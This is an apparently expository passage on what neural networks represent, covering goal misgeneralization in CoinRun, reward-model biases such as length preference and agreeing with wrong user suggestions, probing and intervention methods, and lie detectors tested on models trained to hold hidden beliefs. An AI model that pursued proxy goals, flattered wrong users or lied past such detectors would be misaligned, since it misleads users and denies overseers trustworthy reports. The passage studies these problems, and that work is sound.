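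In Dennett's other example, a man who wants to be alive in the twenty-fifth century builds a robot to protect him while he is frozen for four hundred years. He can't foresee what it will meet, so it has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, including deals with other robots. On Searle's view, the robot's goals are only derived from its maker's. But Richard Dawkins had described living things as survival machines for their genes. If that is right, Dennett argued, our goals derive from our genes' "interests" in the same way, and our intentionality is no more original than the robot's.

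A natural objection is that genes have no interests. Searle would say that natural selection has only as-if intentionality, so nothing can derive real intentionality from it. Dennett agreed that there is no mind at the start of the chain, but he thought this supported his own view. If meaning can arise from things that have none, as he also argued against Fodor, a designed robot could acquire it too.

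The robot seems a more convincing example of a machine with its own criteria than the coin detector. The detector's owner can change what counts as a mistake by signing a new contract, even though the detector goes on working exactly as before. Nobody can change what a person wants by signing a contract, and the robot is more like the person, since its goals guide its plans whether or not anyone remembers why its maker built it. A machine could therefore have goals or criteria of its own in a modest sense, though this doesn't settle whether it is conscious of them.

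Even the coin detector has a criterion in the more basic sense, since in both countries it accepts coins by size, weight and metal.

### Who wrote the rules?

The systems reply may be easier to believe about a language model than about the Chinese room. The chip that multiplies the model's numbers plays the man's role, and nobody expects a chip to understand Chinese. No person could memorise the whole model and then report that he still didn't understand. A language model therefore lacks the man whose ignorance made the original story so persuasive, but this doesn't show that the model understands anything.

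Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend something close to the whole-room view in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), which argues that systems like ChatGPT understand language and have beliefs and intentions. They start from what the whole system does, such as answering questions and making suggestions. If it answers a question, they argue, it knows something, and if it knows something, it has beliefs. They deny that these descriptions are loose talk, like calling a lawn thirsty. They also deny that a system doesn't understand because it is "just predicting words", since a low-level description of a system doesn't exclude a higher-level one. Searle would reject their starting point, because he thought that the room doesn't answer questions in the sense that implies knowledge, but he would need a reason for this that doesn't depend on the man's failure to understand Chinese.

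Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, credits the rulebook with knowledge instead, and says this isn't the systems reply. Chinese speakers can ask for the product of any two numbers, so a finite book can't be a table like Block's and must contain a general method. Choi defines the "intelligence density" of a system as log *N* / *C*, where *N* is the number of independent outputs it can produce and *C* is the length of its complete description. A table of the 100 products of single-digit numbers, at about 7 bits each, has a density of log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. As the table grows to cover larger numbers, its density falls towards zero, which Choi counts as only memorising. A general method of multiplication stays the same length however large the numbers get, so its density grows without limit, which Choi counts as knowing.

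This is a useful way to distinguish a method from a look-up table, but Searle never assumed the rulebook was a look-up table. A man could follow a general method of multiplication without realising that the marks were numerals. Choi claims to refute the premise that syntax is insufficient for semantics, though only in domains where we can specify which outputs are correct. But specifying them seems to bring in the meaning from outside. An output is the correct product only if the marks stand for numbers, and Searle was asking what makes them stand for numbers. Choi leaves the origin of intentionality for another work.

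Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, includes a connection to the world in his definition of understanding. A system understands a property of something if it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, if stable principles connect the model with the thing, and if the model supports reliable predictions. He argues that neural networks often meet these conditions, although their understanding tends to be fragmented. He calls the account deliberately thin and doesn't offer it as an analysis of the ordinary word, so Searle could accept that networks understand in Freeborn's sense and still deny that they understand in Searle's. Moisl instead suggests assuming that Searle is right and trying to build systems in which intentionality is one of the causes of their behavior.

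Trained networks differ from the room in how they get their rules, which matters to Searle's account of where meaning comes from. Programmers who understood Chinese could have written the room's rules, so it was natural to say that any understanding belonged to them. Choi similarly says that the rulebook's intelligence came from its author but then operates without him. But engineers who train a network to find complaints don't write its rules for finding them, and the network may end up selecting by a property that none of them had in mind. They can still decide what a "yes" on their screens means, but they didn't supply the criterion that produces that output, and they may have to run experiments to find out what it is.

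## Which criterion does a network learn when several fit its training data?

Engineers who train a network supply examples and a measure of error, called the loss, but they don't write the network's criterion. The training procedure changes the network in small steps that reduce the loss. The loss normally depends only on the network's outputs for the examples it has seen. If two rules give the same outputs for those examples, they have the same loss, so something other than the examples must determine which rule the network learns.

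### A network with two weights

Suppose a small network receives two numbers for each of the quarry's 1,000 stones. The colour number is 2 for red and −2 for green, and the shape number is 1 for round and −1 for square. Colour might get the bigger numbers because the camera picks it up more strongly. The network multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The right score is 1 for the red round stones and −1 for the green square ones, and the loss is the squared difference between the network's score and the right one.

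Each step of training calculates how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, then moves both weights in the direction that reduces the loss. The bigger a weight's effect on the loss, the further it moves. If both weights start at 0 and the step size is 0.05, training goes like this:

| Step | Colour weight | Shape weight | Score for a red round stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
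| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.875 |
| Eventually | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

The loss is zero whenever twice the colour weight plus the shape weight equals 1. Two solutions are a colour weight of 0.5 with a shape weight of 0, which is the rule "red", and a colour weight of 0 with a shape weight of 1, which is the rule "round". Training reaches neither, but it ends up closer to "red". A green round stone gets −0.8 for its colour and 0.2 for its shape, so its score is −0.6 and the network rejects it.

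The labels fit colour and shape equally well. The network relied more on colour because the colour inputs had larger values, so the colour weight grew faster, and both weights stopped changing once the error was gone. The result also depends on the initial weights. If they had been 0 for colour and 1 for shape, the loss would have been zero from the beginning, and the network would have kept sorting by shape.

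The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented "grue" to raise the same problem about human reasoning. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but Goodman thought we expect the next one to be green because people have long used the word "green" to make predictions. A network has no such history, but it has an inductive bias, a tendency to learn some of the rules that fit its data and not others.

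### Digits, cars and trucks

In 2020 Shah and colleagues tested this bias in larger networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes their experiment. Each picture combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, a 0 with a car in the first class and a 1 with a truck in the second, so either half was enough to classify every picture correctly. The researchers trained a variety of networks, and in every case the predictions depended entirely on the digit and stayed the same when the photograph was replaced. The same was true of bigger networks and of groups of networks whose predictions were combined by vote.

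Shah and colleagues attributed this to a simplicity bias, since a 0 is easier to tell from a 1 than a car is from a truck. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) summarises the body of work that includes their experiment. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues found that the language model BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another partly by whether the two share words. Geirhos and colleagues named such behaviour "shortcut learning" in 2020. In 2022 D'Amour and colleagues showed that models that do equally well in training often behave differently once deployed, a problem they called underspecification.

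Recent work complicates the simplicity account. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* finds that the strongest components of what networks learn from the paired pictures generally do carry information about the photographs. This is compatible with the 2020 result if a network can represent information about the car without using it to classify the picture.

The bias also depends on the network's design. Each unit in a network applies a simple mathematical function to its input before passing on the result. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on similar pairs of images and changed only this function. With the standard function, the network relied mostly on the digits. With two alternatives, its reliance shifted towards one half of the picture or the other. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), some researchers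 have found a preference for simple functions even in untrained networks with random weights, so the preference doesn't come from gradient descent alone.

The order in which a network learns features also helps decide which criterion it uses. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) used coloured digits, with 0 to 4 in one class, 90% of them red, and 5 to 9 in the other, 90% of them green. Colour accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the raw images, and features that vary this much tend to be learned first. Colour had the same advantage in the network with two weights.

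A feature that a network learns early can then keep it from learning others. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studied images in which fine texture predicts the label better than broad, gradual patterns do. The networks still relied on a few broad patterns. Once those had removed most of the error, little error remained to make the network learn the texture.

A network can therefore learn a shortcut even if it fits the data slightly worse than its rival. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) explain when this should happen. They treat learning as compressing the labels into as few bits as possible, counting both the rule and the corrections it needs. Suppose one rule takes 10 bits to state and gets 90% of the labels right, while another takes 1,000 bits and gets them all right. Correcting the simple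 rule takes about 0.47 bits per example. With 1,000 examples, the simple rule and its corrections take about 480 bits, compared with 1,000 for the complex rule. With 10,000 examples, they take about 4,700 bits, while the complex rule still takes 1,000. The complex rule gives the shorter total once there are more than about 2,100 examples.

On a partly artificial benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple features to complex ones in the order the theory predicts. More data can also lead a network to adopt a complex cue that is unreliable outside the training data. According to the theory, if the simple rule were right every time, no amount of data of the same kind would lead the network to switch to the complex one. An engineer who wants the complex rule would have to add cases where the two rules give different answers.

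### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained agents handle new levels. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right. The agent's only reward is for getting the coin.

In training, "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separated them after training by putting the coin in random places. The agent still navigated the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

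The agent sometimes got the coin without aiming for it, because the coin was in its way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent, which shows how often an agent would get the coin merely in passing, got it in 55.50%. Without this comparison, the 59.13% could be mistaken for evidence that the agent often aimed for the coin.

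Surprisingly little variety in the training levels was enough to change the outcome. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training. The resulting agent went for the coin wherever it was, even in parts of the level where it had never seen one. The training levels only needed enough different coin positions to make running to the end a worse rule than getting the coin.

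### Is there one thing that training selects for?

Many people who work on AI safety see the CoinRun agent as a small example of a larger danger, and they often compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, but people use contraception. In the same way, they argue, a network may learn to pursue something other than what its engineers rewarded.

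In an online debate about this comparison, one side objected that evolution never selected for fitness. When soot blackened English cities, dark peppered moths did better than light ones, and when the air cleared, the light ones did better again. Each time, selection favoured a particular colour, and fitness only measured how strongly it did so. A breeder who keeps the palest moths is likewise selecting for paleness. Those moths are the fittest by definition, since they leave the most offspring, but it would be odd to say he is selecting for fitness. On this view, evolution had no single goal for humans to depart from. A network that gets the same reward throughout training might therefore learn the intended goal more reliably than the comparison suggests.

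The other side replied that one rule can cover the changing targets. If a climate alternates between cold and warm, selection favours long fur at some times and short fur at others. It also favours the rule "long fur when it is cold and short fur when it is warm". With enough conditions added, a rule like this amounts to pursuing fitness. Selection favours every rule that succeeds in the conditions that actually occur, and which one evolves depends largely on which are simple enough. A dragonfly's brain is too small to reason about fitness, so the dragonfly has a collection of simpler habits.

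A behavioural selection model applies this reasoning to AI. It predicts that a system will have motives that would have led to the behaviour that training reinforced. In CoinRun, an agent would have behaved in the rewarded way whether it wanted the coin, wanted to reach the right-hand end or wanted the reward itself. The model therefore can't single out one motive without assumptions about which is simplest or which the network learns first.

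The two sides seem to be using "selects for" in different ways. It can refer to what the reward depends on, which in CoinRun is the coin, since the agent would get no reward for reaching the end if the coin were missing. By the causal test that Sober used against Fodor, training selected for getting the coin. But "selects for" can also refer to what the successful agent responds to, which was the layout of the level. What a frog responds to likewise differs from what feeds it. So even if the reward has a single, constant target, the agent may learn to pursue something else.

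### When the better answer is usually longer

A reward model is a network trained to select among a language model's answers by giving each one a score. Developers may generate many answers to the same question and keep the one with the highest score, or train the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. Either way, the reward model's criterion is whatever raises the score.

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers in which a person, or another model, has marked the better one. If the scores of answers A and B are *r*(A) and *r*(B), the usual formula for the probability that A is better is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). If A scores 2 points higher than B, this probability is about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the marked preferences as probable as possible.

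Preference data don't determine a unique criterion. Adding 100 points to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change the probability that one answer is preferred to another, though that is harmless. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out a more serious problem: many different reward functions explain the same preferences, and a superficial feature can be indistinguishable from one that matters.

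Suppose the better answer is the longer one in 90% of the training pairs. A rule that always prefers the longer answer gets 90% of them right. On a balanced test, in which the better answer is longer half the time, it gets 50%, the same as guessing. Now suppose the network can identify the better answer in 60% of pairs, whatever their lengths. In the other 40%, it can choose at random or pick the longer answer.

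| Rule | Training pairs (better answer longer in 90%) | Balanced test (longer in 50%) | Conflict test (never longer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefer the longer answer | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Judge quality, otherwise guess at random | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Judge quality, otherwise prefer the longer answer | 96% | 80% | 60% |

The third rule does best in training, so training will tend to favour it. Its use of length doesn't show on the balanced test, where it does as well as the second rule, but it does show on the conflict test, where length always points to the wrong answer.

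Standard tests may not even be balanced. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench2, a widely used test for reward models, for superficial cues that predict the right answer. In the questions about safety, apologetic refusals predicted it without exception wherever they occurred. Length helped to predict it even in a part of the test whose labels were meant to be neutral. A reward model could get some credit on these questions without judging what the answers say. (In one of the six parts, on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate cues turned out to be significant.)

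### What current reward models prefer

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured five possible biases with counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer that differ mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add a feature, such as extra length or jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had any side effects of rewriting. The researchers compared models' choices with the majority verdict of three people on each pair.

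The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time and the wordier version higher 60.1% of the time. Averaged over all five features, their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. But a strong preference isn't necessarily a mistake, because people favored lists about as often as the reward models did. Conflicts were most common for jargon and vague answers, occurring in more than half of the pairs.

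The reward models' training data suggest how these preferences arose. When only one of two answers used a list, people had preferred that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had preferred it just 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models preferred jargon much more strongly than people did. A slight imbalance in the data can apparently become a strong preference in the model, as one might expect if the cue is easy to learn.

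Trying to remove a bias can reverse it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems, with correct answers of about 170 words and padded versions of about 480. An older model favoured the padded correct answers over incorrect ones, but did no better than chance when the answers had their normal lengths. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to prevent a preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that ordinary reward models marked down longer answers in mathematics.

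Fein and colleagues found other biases as well. When a correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. They also tested what happens when a user suggests an answer, using only questions that the reward model got right without any suggestion:

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the older model) | 63% | 60% |
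| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

A model that decided whether to agree based only on whether the user was right would have 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The AllenAI model almost always agreed with users who were right, but it also agreed with most who were wrong, so its good results in the second column come partly from a tendency to agree. Measuring only helpful agreement would have hidden this tendency, just as testing only on levels with the coin at the end hid what the CoinRun agent had learned.

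### Adding the missing cases

Counterfactual pairs can also correct a bias, because they supply cases the original data lacked, in which the biased criterion and the intended one favor different answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, rewrote the worse answer to include it, and kept the label. A reward model that had learned to prefer jargon would rank these pairs incorrectly, so training on them would push it away from that preference.

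The effect depends on how many pairs with a lengthened worse answer are added. If the longer answer is better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, adding 800 such pairs makes it better in 900 and worse in 900, so length no longer predicts which answer is better. Adding 1,700 instead makes the longer answer worse in 1,800 pairs, and the network can then improve its score by preferring *shorter* answers. Fein and colleagues' newer models may have picked up their bias against length in a similar way.

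In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, this extra training reduced the average rate of conflict with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the altered answer fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. Conflicts fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. They rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the models had already chosen answers with lists as often as people did, and flattering answers less often.

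The results are less encouraging on a harder test. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs from a public collection of human preferences in which style conflicts with the preferred answer. The models got an average of 32.8% right, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Further training on counterfactual pairs raised the average to 37.0% but made one model slightly worse. The researchers' own method, which edits only the last step of the network's calculation, raised the average to 50.8%, a large improvement but only to about the level of guessing. The gains also varied a lot, with one model going from 20.3% to 56.1% and another from 36.2% to 43.6%.

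These methods need a list of suspected biases, and the features that people think of may not be the ones that matter. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose explanations of a reward model's choices without such a list. They tested each explanation by checking whether adding the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer raised its score, and whether removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowered its score. Only 48% of the explanations from the best version of their system passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's, depending on the reward model. They used the biases they found to build new counterfactual pairs, and report that training on these pairs made the reward models harder to exploit without much loss of general ability.

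### Removing one cue

A reward model's bias matters more when a language model is learning from its scores. The language model gradually shifts towards whatever scores well, so the reward model ends up scoring kinds of answer it didn't see in training. These can include answers whose length is a poor guide to their quality. When Liu and colleagues trained a small language model with an unedited reward model, its average answer grew from 274 words to 331, but an independent model's quality rating barely changed. With the edited reward model, the average was 285 words and the quality rating was higher.

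But correcting one bias can increase the effect of another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a reward model and subtracted points for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its answers. The largest penalty shortened answers from an average of 204 tokens to 170, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a check that used only those would have missed the problem. Without the penalty, the same training left both confidence and accuracy at their original levels. One likely reason is that hedging makes answers longer and reward models tend to score it lower, so leaving it out shortens answers without lowering the score.

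The researchers call this reward bias substitution. They also prove that no score based on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows how good every answer really is. Their proof keeps the reward model and the correction fixed and varies only the language model trained with them. The correction works for one language model but replaces one bias with another in a second model.

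None of the 30 published studies in one survey reports enough evidence to show that its correction to a reward model worked. The survey recommends using the corrected reward model to train at least two different language models, or to select among their answers, then measuring how the answers change in length, confidence and flattery. Even this test could rule out a shift only towards the features it measured.

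## How can researchers tell which property a network represents?

Researchers can show that length raises a reward model's score by comparing its scores for different answers, but to find out whether any state inside the network represents length, they have to examine the network's internal activity. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from that activity.

### Training a probe

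Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model tracks whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They label a collection of sentences, run them through the model and record one layer's activity as a long list of numbers for each sentence. Without changing the model, they train a probe to predict the labels from these lists alone, then test it on lists from new sentences.

If the layer had only two units, its activity might be near (2, 5) for singular subjects and (4, 1) for plural ones. A probe could subtract the second number from the first and output "plural" if the result is above zero. Real layers have thousands of units, but a typical probe still just multiplies each unit's activity by a weight and adds up the results.

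Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains how a probe's success measures information. If half the subjects are singular, someone who knows nothing else about a sentence has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether its subject is singular or plural. The probe's average loss, in bits, is an upper limit on the uncertainty left for someone who knows the layer's activity. So a loss of 0.2 bits means the activity carries at least 0.8 bits of information about this.

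A probe's success is weak evidence that a network represents a property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, the internal states of models like BERT contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. A powerful probe could therefore succeed by working out the property itself. Similarly, a Finnish speaker can tell from a tape of a quarrel in Finnish who is angry, but the tape recorder makes no use of that information. Researchers try to avoid this problem by keeping probes simple and checking that a probe of the same design can't learn random labels, which it could do only by memorising them.

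Even a simple probe can't separate properties that coincide in its training data. If researchers trained a probe for "round" on the quarry's 1,000 stones, it would succeed even if the network's state depended only on colour. The "round" and "red" labels are identical for all 1,000 stones, so training for either property produces the same probe.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probes with theories, such as Dretske's, that explain representation in terms of information. A successful probe would be strong evidence of representation if carrying information were enough for it. But Dretske required more, because a state that only carries information can't be wrong.

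### Information, use and error

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property:

1. The activity carries information about the property.
2. The network uses this information to perform its task.
3. The activity can misrepresent the property.

Researchers can use a probe to test whether a model's internal state contains information about a property. To test whether the model uses that information, they have to change the internal state and see how the output changes. For example, a model given "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun is singular. If the model uses information about the subject's number, erasing that information should make it worse at choosing the verb. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that a 2022 experiment of this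 kind did make models worse at choosing verbs.

Researchers test for misrepresentation by correcting the network's internal state rather than erasing information from it. Harding imagines a case in which BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, shifting the relevant state towards "noun" and changing nothing else should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

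Accounts differ on the third criterion, which requires that a representation can be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. Millière and Buckner keep it, but say that interventions alone can't establish that a state meets it. Researchers also need a theory, such as Millikan's, of what the state is supposed to be about.

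In the quarry's network, state K opened the gate for a worthless stone that someone had painted red. Switching K off would keep the gate shut, which is an improvement if the task is to find iron but a mistake if it is to find red stones. Harding takes the standard of success from the task, so her test can't show whether K misrepresents iron or redness until someone specifies the task.

### Changing one square of an Othello board

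Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. A player must place a disc so that a line of the opponent's discs is trapped between it and another of the player's discs, and then flips the trapped discs.

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on written lists of Othello moves. It never received a picture of the board, but probes could read from its activity whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or nothing. The researchers then changed the activity. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of changing the state for square e4 from "black" to "white", after which the network made moves better suited to a board with a white disc there.

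For example, suppose it is black's turn, c4 is empty, d4 is white and e4 is black. Black can play c4 because that traps the white disc on d4. If e4 were white and the rest of the row were empty, c4 would trap nothing in that row. So if no other line makes c4 legal, a network that uses its internal state for e4 should stop proposing c4 when researchers change that state from black to white, even though the input moves are the same.

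This is much better evidence than a probe's success. The change made the network play as if the board were different, in the way the hypothesis predicted, rather than just making it play worse. That would be hard to explain if the network didn't use the state that the probe found.

Researchers could still describe the state wrongly. If they used only positions in which it was black's turn, "black" and "belonging to the player whose turn it is" would apply to the same pieces, so the probe and the interventions would work equally well under either description. Researchers could tell the two apart by testing positions in which it is white's turn.

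The experiment also doesn't show that the network has a unified model of the game. Millière and Buckner cite later work suggesting that it learned a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules that together give a reliable answer. Nor is there evidence that it plans by playing out several moves on its internal board.

### How an intervention can mislead

The same activity in a network can carry information about several properties, so changing the activity to remove one may also remove another. Harding's example is a model that has to complete "The man with the children ___ at us" with "waves" rather than "wave". Suppose researchers erase the information about which nouns are singular, and the model can no longer choose the right verb. They can't be sure it was using that information, because they may also have destroyed information about the sentence's structure, which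 the model needed to identify "man" as the subject.

Harding therefore requires that an intervention leave the outputs of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Researchers can't check every other property, so they have to choose the ones that could plausibly explain the result. They can also compare the intervention with random changes of the same size.

An intervention can also have no effect even though the network uses the property. Another part of the network may take over, or the researchers may have failed to erase all the information. One common method repeatedly removes whatever a linear probe can detect, but a more complex probe can sometimes still detect the property afterwards. Conversely, a large change may put the network into a state unlike any it normally enters, and researchers can then learn little from its strange behaviour about how it usually works.

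Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, met this kind of difficulty when they turned some of Fodor's conditions on concepts into tests. They made pictures in 18 classes, each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and a clean or fuzzy outline. The networks did well on several tests. For example, removing the information about one feature left the information about the others intact. But removing a feature should also have reduced the networks to guessing about classes that depended on it, and it didn't. The networks' answers may not have depended on the feature the probe had found, or the researchers may not have removed enough of it, since they took out only its most prominent trace. Lovering and Pavlick think better tools might settle the matter.

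In some cases better tools may not reveal which property a network represents. Harding suggests that if two properties were so closely correlated in training that no intervention can change the information about one without changing the information about the other, there may be no fact about which one the network represents. This resembles Bergman's view of the frog. But whether the two can be separated depends on what changes are possible inside the network, which researchers can investigate.

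### True, or only likely to be written?

The problem of coincident properties is especially serious for truth. Developers want to know whether a language model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones, partly because that might reveal when it is lying. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements labelled true or false and got high accuracy. The statements included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none contained the word "not".

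Many properties other than truth fit such data:

| Statement | True | True if "not" is ignored | Most people would accept it | Likely to appear in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Penguins can fly | no | no | no | no |
| Paris is not the capital of France | no | yes | no | no |
| Penguins can not fly | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The colour red makes bulls angry | no | no | yes | yes |
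| 8,417 is an odd number | yes | yes | yes | no |

The first two statements can't separate any of these properties, and a thousand more like them wouldn't either.

When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the negated statements, the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). It fell even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. A probe that ignored "not" would do about as badly. If it classified 80% of the plain statements correctly, it would get only 20% of their negations right, and so 50% of an equal mixture. Millière and Buckner say that the probes did worse than chance on the negations, as such a probe would, although this doesn't prove that ignoring "not" was the only problem.

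Researchers can easily add negations to the training data, but removing every other property that correlates with truth is much harder. They can use only statements whose truth they are sure of, and these tend to be well known and easy to check online.

In 2022 Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method looks for something in the network's activity that behaves consistently across a statement and its negation, as truth does. The researchers don't need to know which of the two is true. For instance, we don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but we know it is one or the other.

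Levinstein and Herrmann found this method fragile too, and argued that consistency is too weak a requirement. Truth in another possible world meets it as well as truth in ours does. For example, in a world where Paris is the capital of Italy, "Paris is the capital of Italy" is true and its negation is false. So consistency alone can't show that a network's state tracks the actual world rather than, say, the world of a novel.

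### When would a state count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four conditions that a state should meet, at least to some degree, before we call it belief-like:

- **Accuracy.** The state should usually be right about questions where we know the answer and expect the model to know it.
- **Coherence.** It should give the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and should also work for statements joined by "and" or changed by "not".
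- **Uniformity.** One way of reading the state should work for every subject. If a high value meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers, the state would fail.
- **Use.** The model should use the state in deciding what to write.

The four conditions rule out many properties other than truth. A state that ignored "not" would fail the coherence condition, and a state that the model never used would fail the use condition. But a state that represents "accepted by the scientific community" might meet all four. To distinguish this property from "true", researchers would need to test the model on false claims that scientists accept, and nobody knows which currently accepted claims are false. Scientists' past mistakes wouldn't help much, because a model trained on recent text has the corrections in its training data.

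Researchers can also test a method on models whose beliefs they have established by other means. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors this way, since they have to determine whether a model believes what it says. Cooney used 13 models specially trained to believe the opposite of what they said, and checked that these hidden beliefs appeared in the models' written reasoning and carried over to other tasks. For comparison, Cooney also used 31 ordinary models given prompts that encouraged them to lie.

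Cooney tested four detectors. Two were probes on the model's internal activity, one used the probabilities that the model gave to words, and the fourth was a judge that read the model's reasoning. On the prompted lies, all four worked better with more capable models. On the models with hidden beliefs, every detector except the judge did much worse. The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (guessing would give 0.5), partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that showed up in the written reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

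One possible explanation is that a prompt to lie leaves its own traces in the network. A probe could learn to detect the prompt, or the model's response to it, and would then fail on a model that lies without being prompted to.

Role-play can also separate truth from other properties. If a user asks a model to speak as a conspiracy theorist, its answers may be false but true according to the character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 answers from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality. Many failed, particularly when the researchers compared correct and incorrect answers from the same character. This comparison matters because a probe that only detected the character could do well on a test that mixed a conspiracy theorist's falsehoods with truths from an ordinary assistant. The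 researchers call for training data in which truth isn't correlated with such other properties.

Several methods for finding an internal representation of truth in language models have detected something else, or have worked only in conditions like those of the probe's training. These results don't rule out such a representation.

### Could researchers record what a network thinks?

Chalmers more ambitiously proposes that researchers try to identify *propositional attitudes* in networks. These are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. He thinks researchers should eventually build a "thought logging" system that records them over time. For a chess program, the log might record that its goal is to win and that it assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen.

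Researchers can't tell whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans" just from knowing that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active. They also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, such as whether it believes that a war has broken out or wants one to. To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, Chalmers allows *generalised* attitudes, which even a thermostat might have.

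He finds that current methods fall well short. Probes need a separate set of labels for each proposition, and don't obviously extend from beliefs to goals. Other researchers have used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses a model's activity so that only a few of its many units are active at once. One version had 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time, and one unit responded especially to the Golden Gate Bridge. This method can find concepts that nobody had thought to look for, but it rarely shows how they combine into propositions. It can also find features that aren't concepts. One unit was active when the model was being sycophantic, but someone can flatter people without having the concept of flattery. Likewise, a state that correlates with a reward model's preference for long answers needn't represent length.

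Researchers can also try to locate a fact in a network and change it. In one case, they altered a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and it then advised visitors to fly to Rome. Although this looked like a change of belief, the altered model didn't supply "the Eiffel Tower" when given "Rome has a tower called". Chalmers also notes that the method treats "cheese" and "fromage" separately, and suspects that researchers have found something about words rather than concepts.

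### Triangular and trilateral inside a network

A probe trained on figures can't detect a hyperintensional difference, such as the one between triangular and trilateral. Every figure gets the same label for both properties, so more data wouldn't help, and a successful probe for one is also a successful probe for the other. Therefore no intervention can meet Harding's condition of changing the information about "triangular" while leaving probes for "trilateral" as they were.

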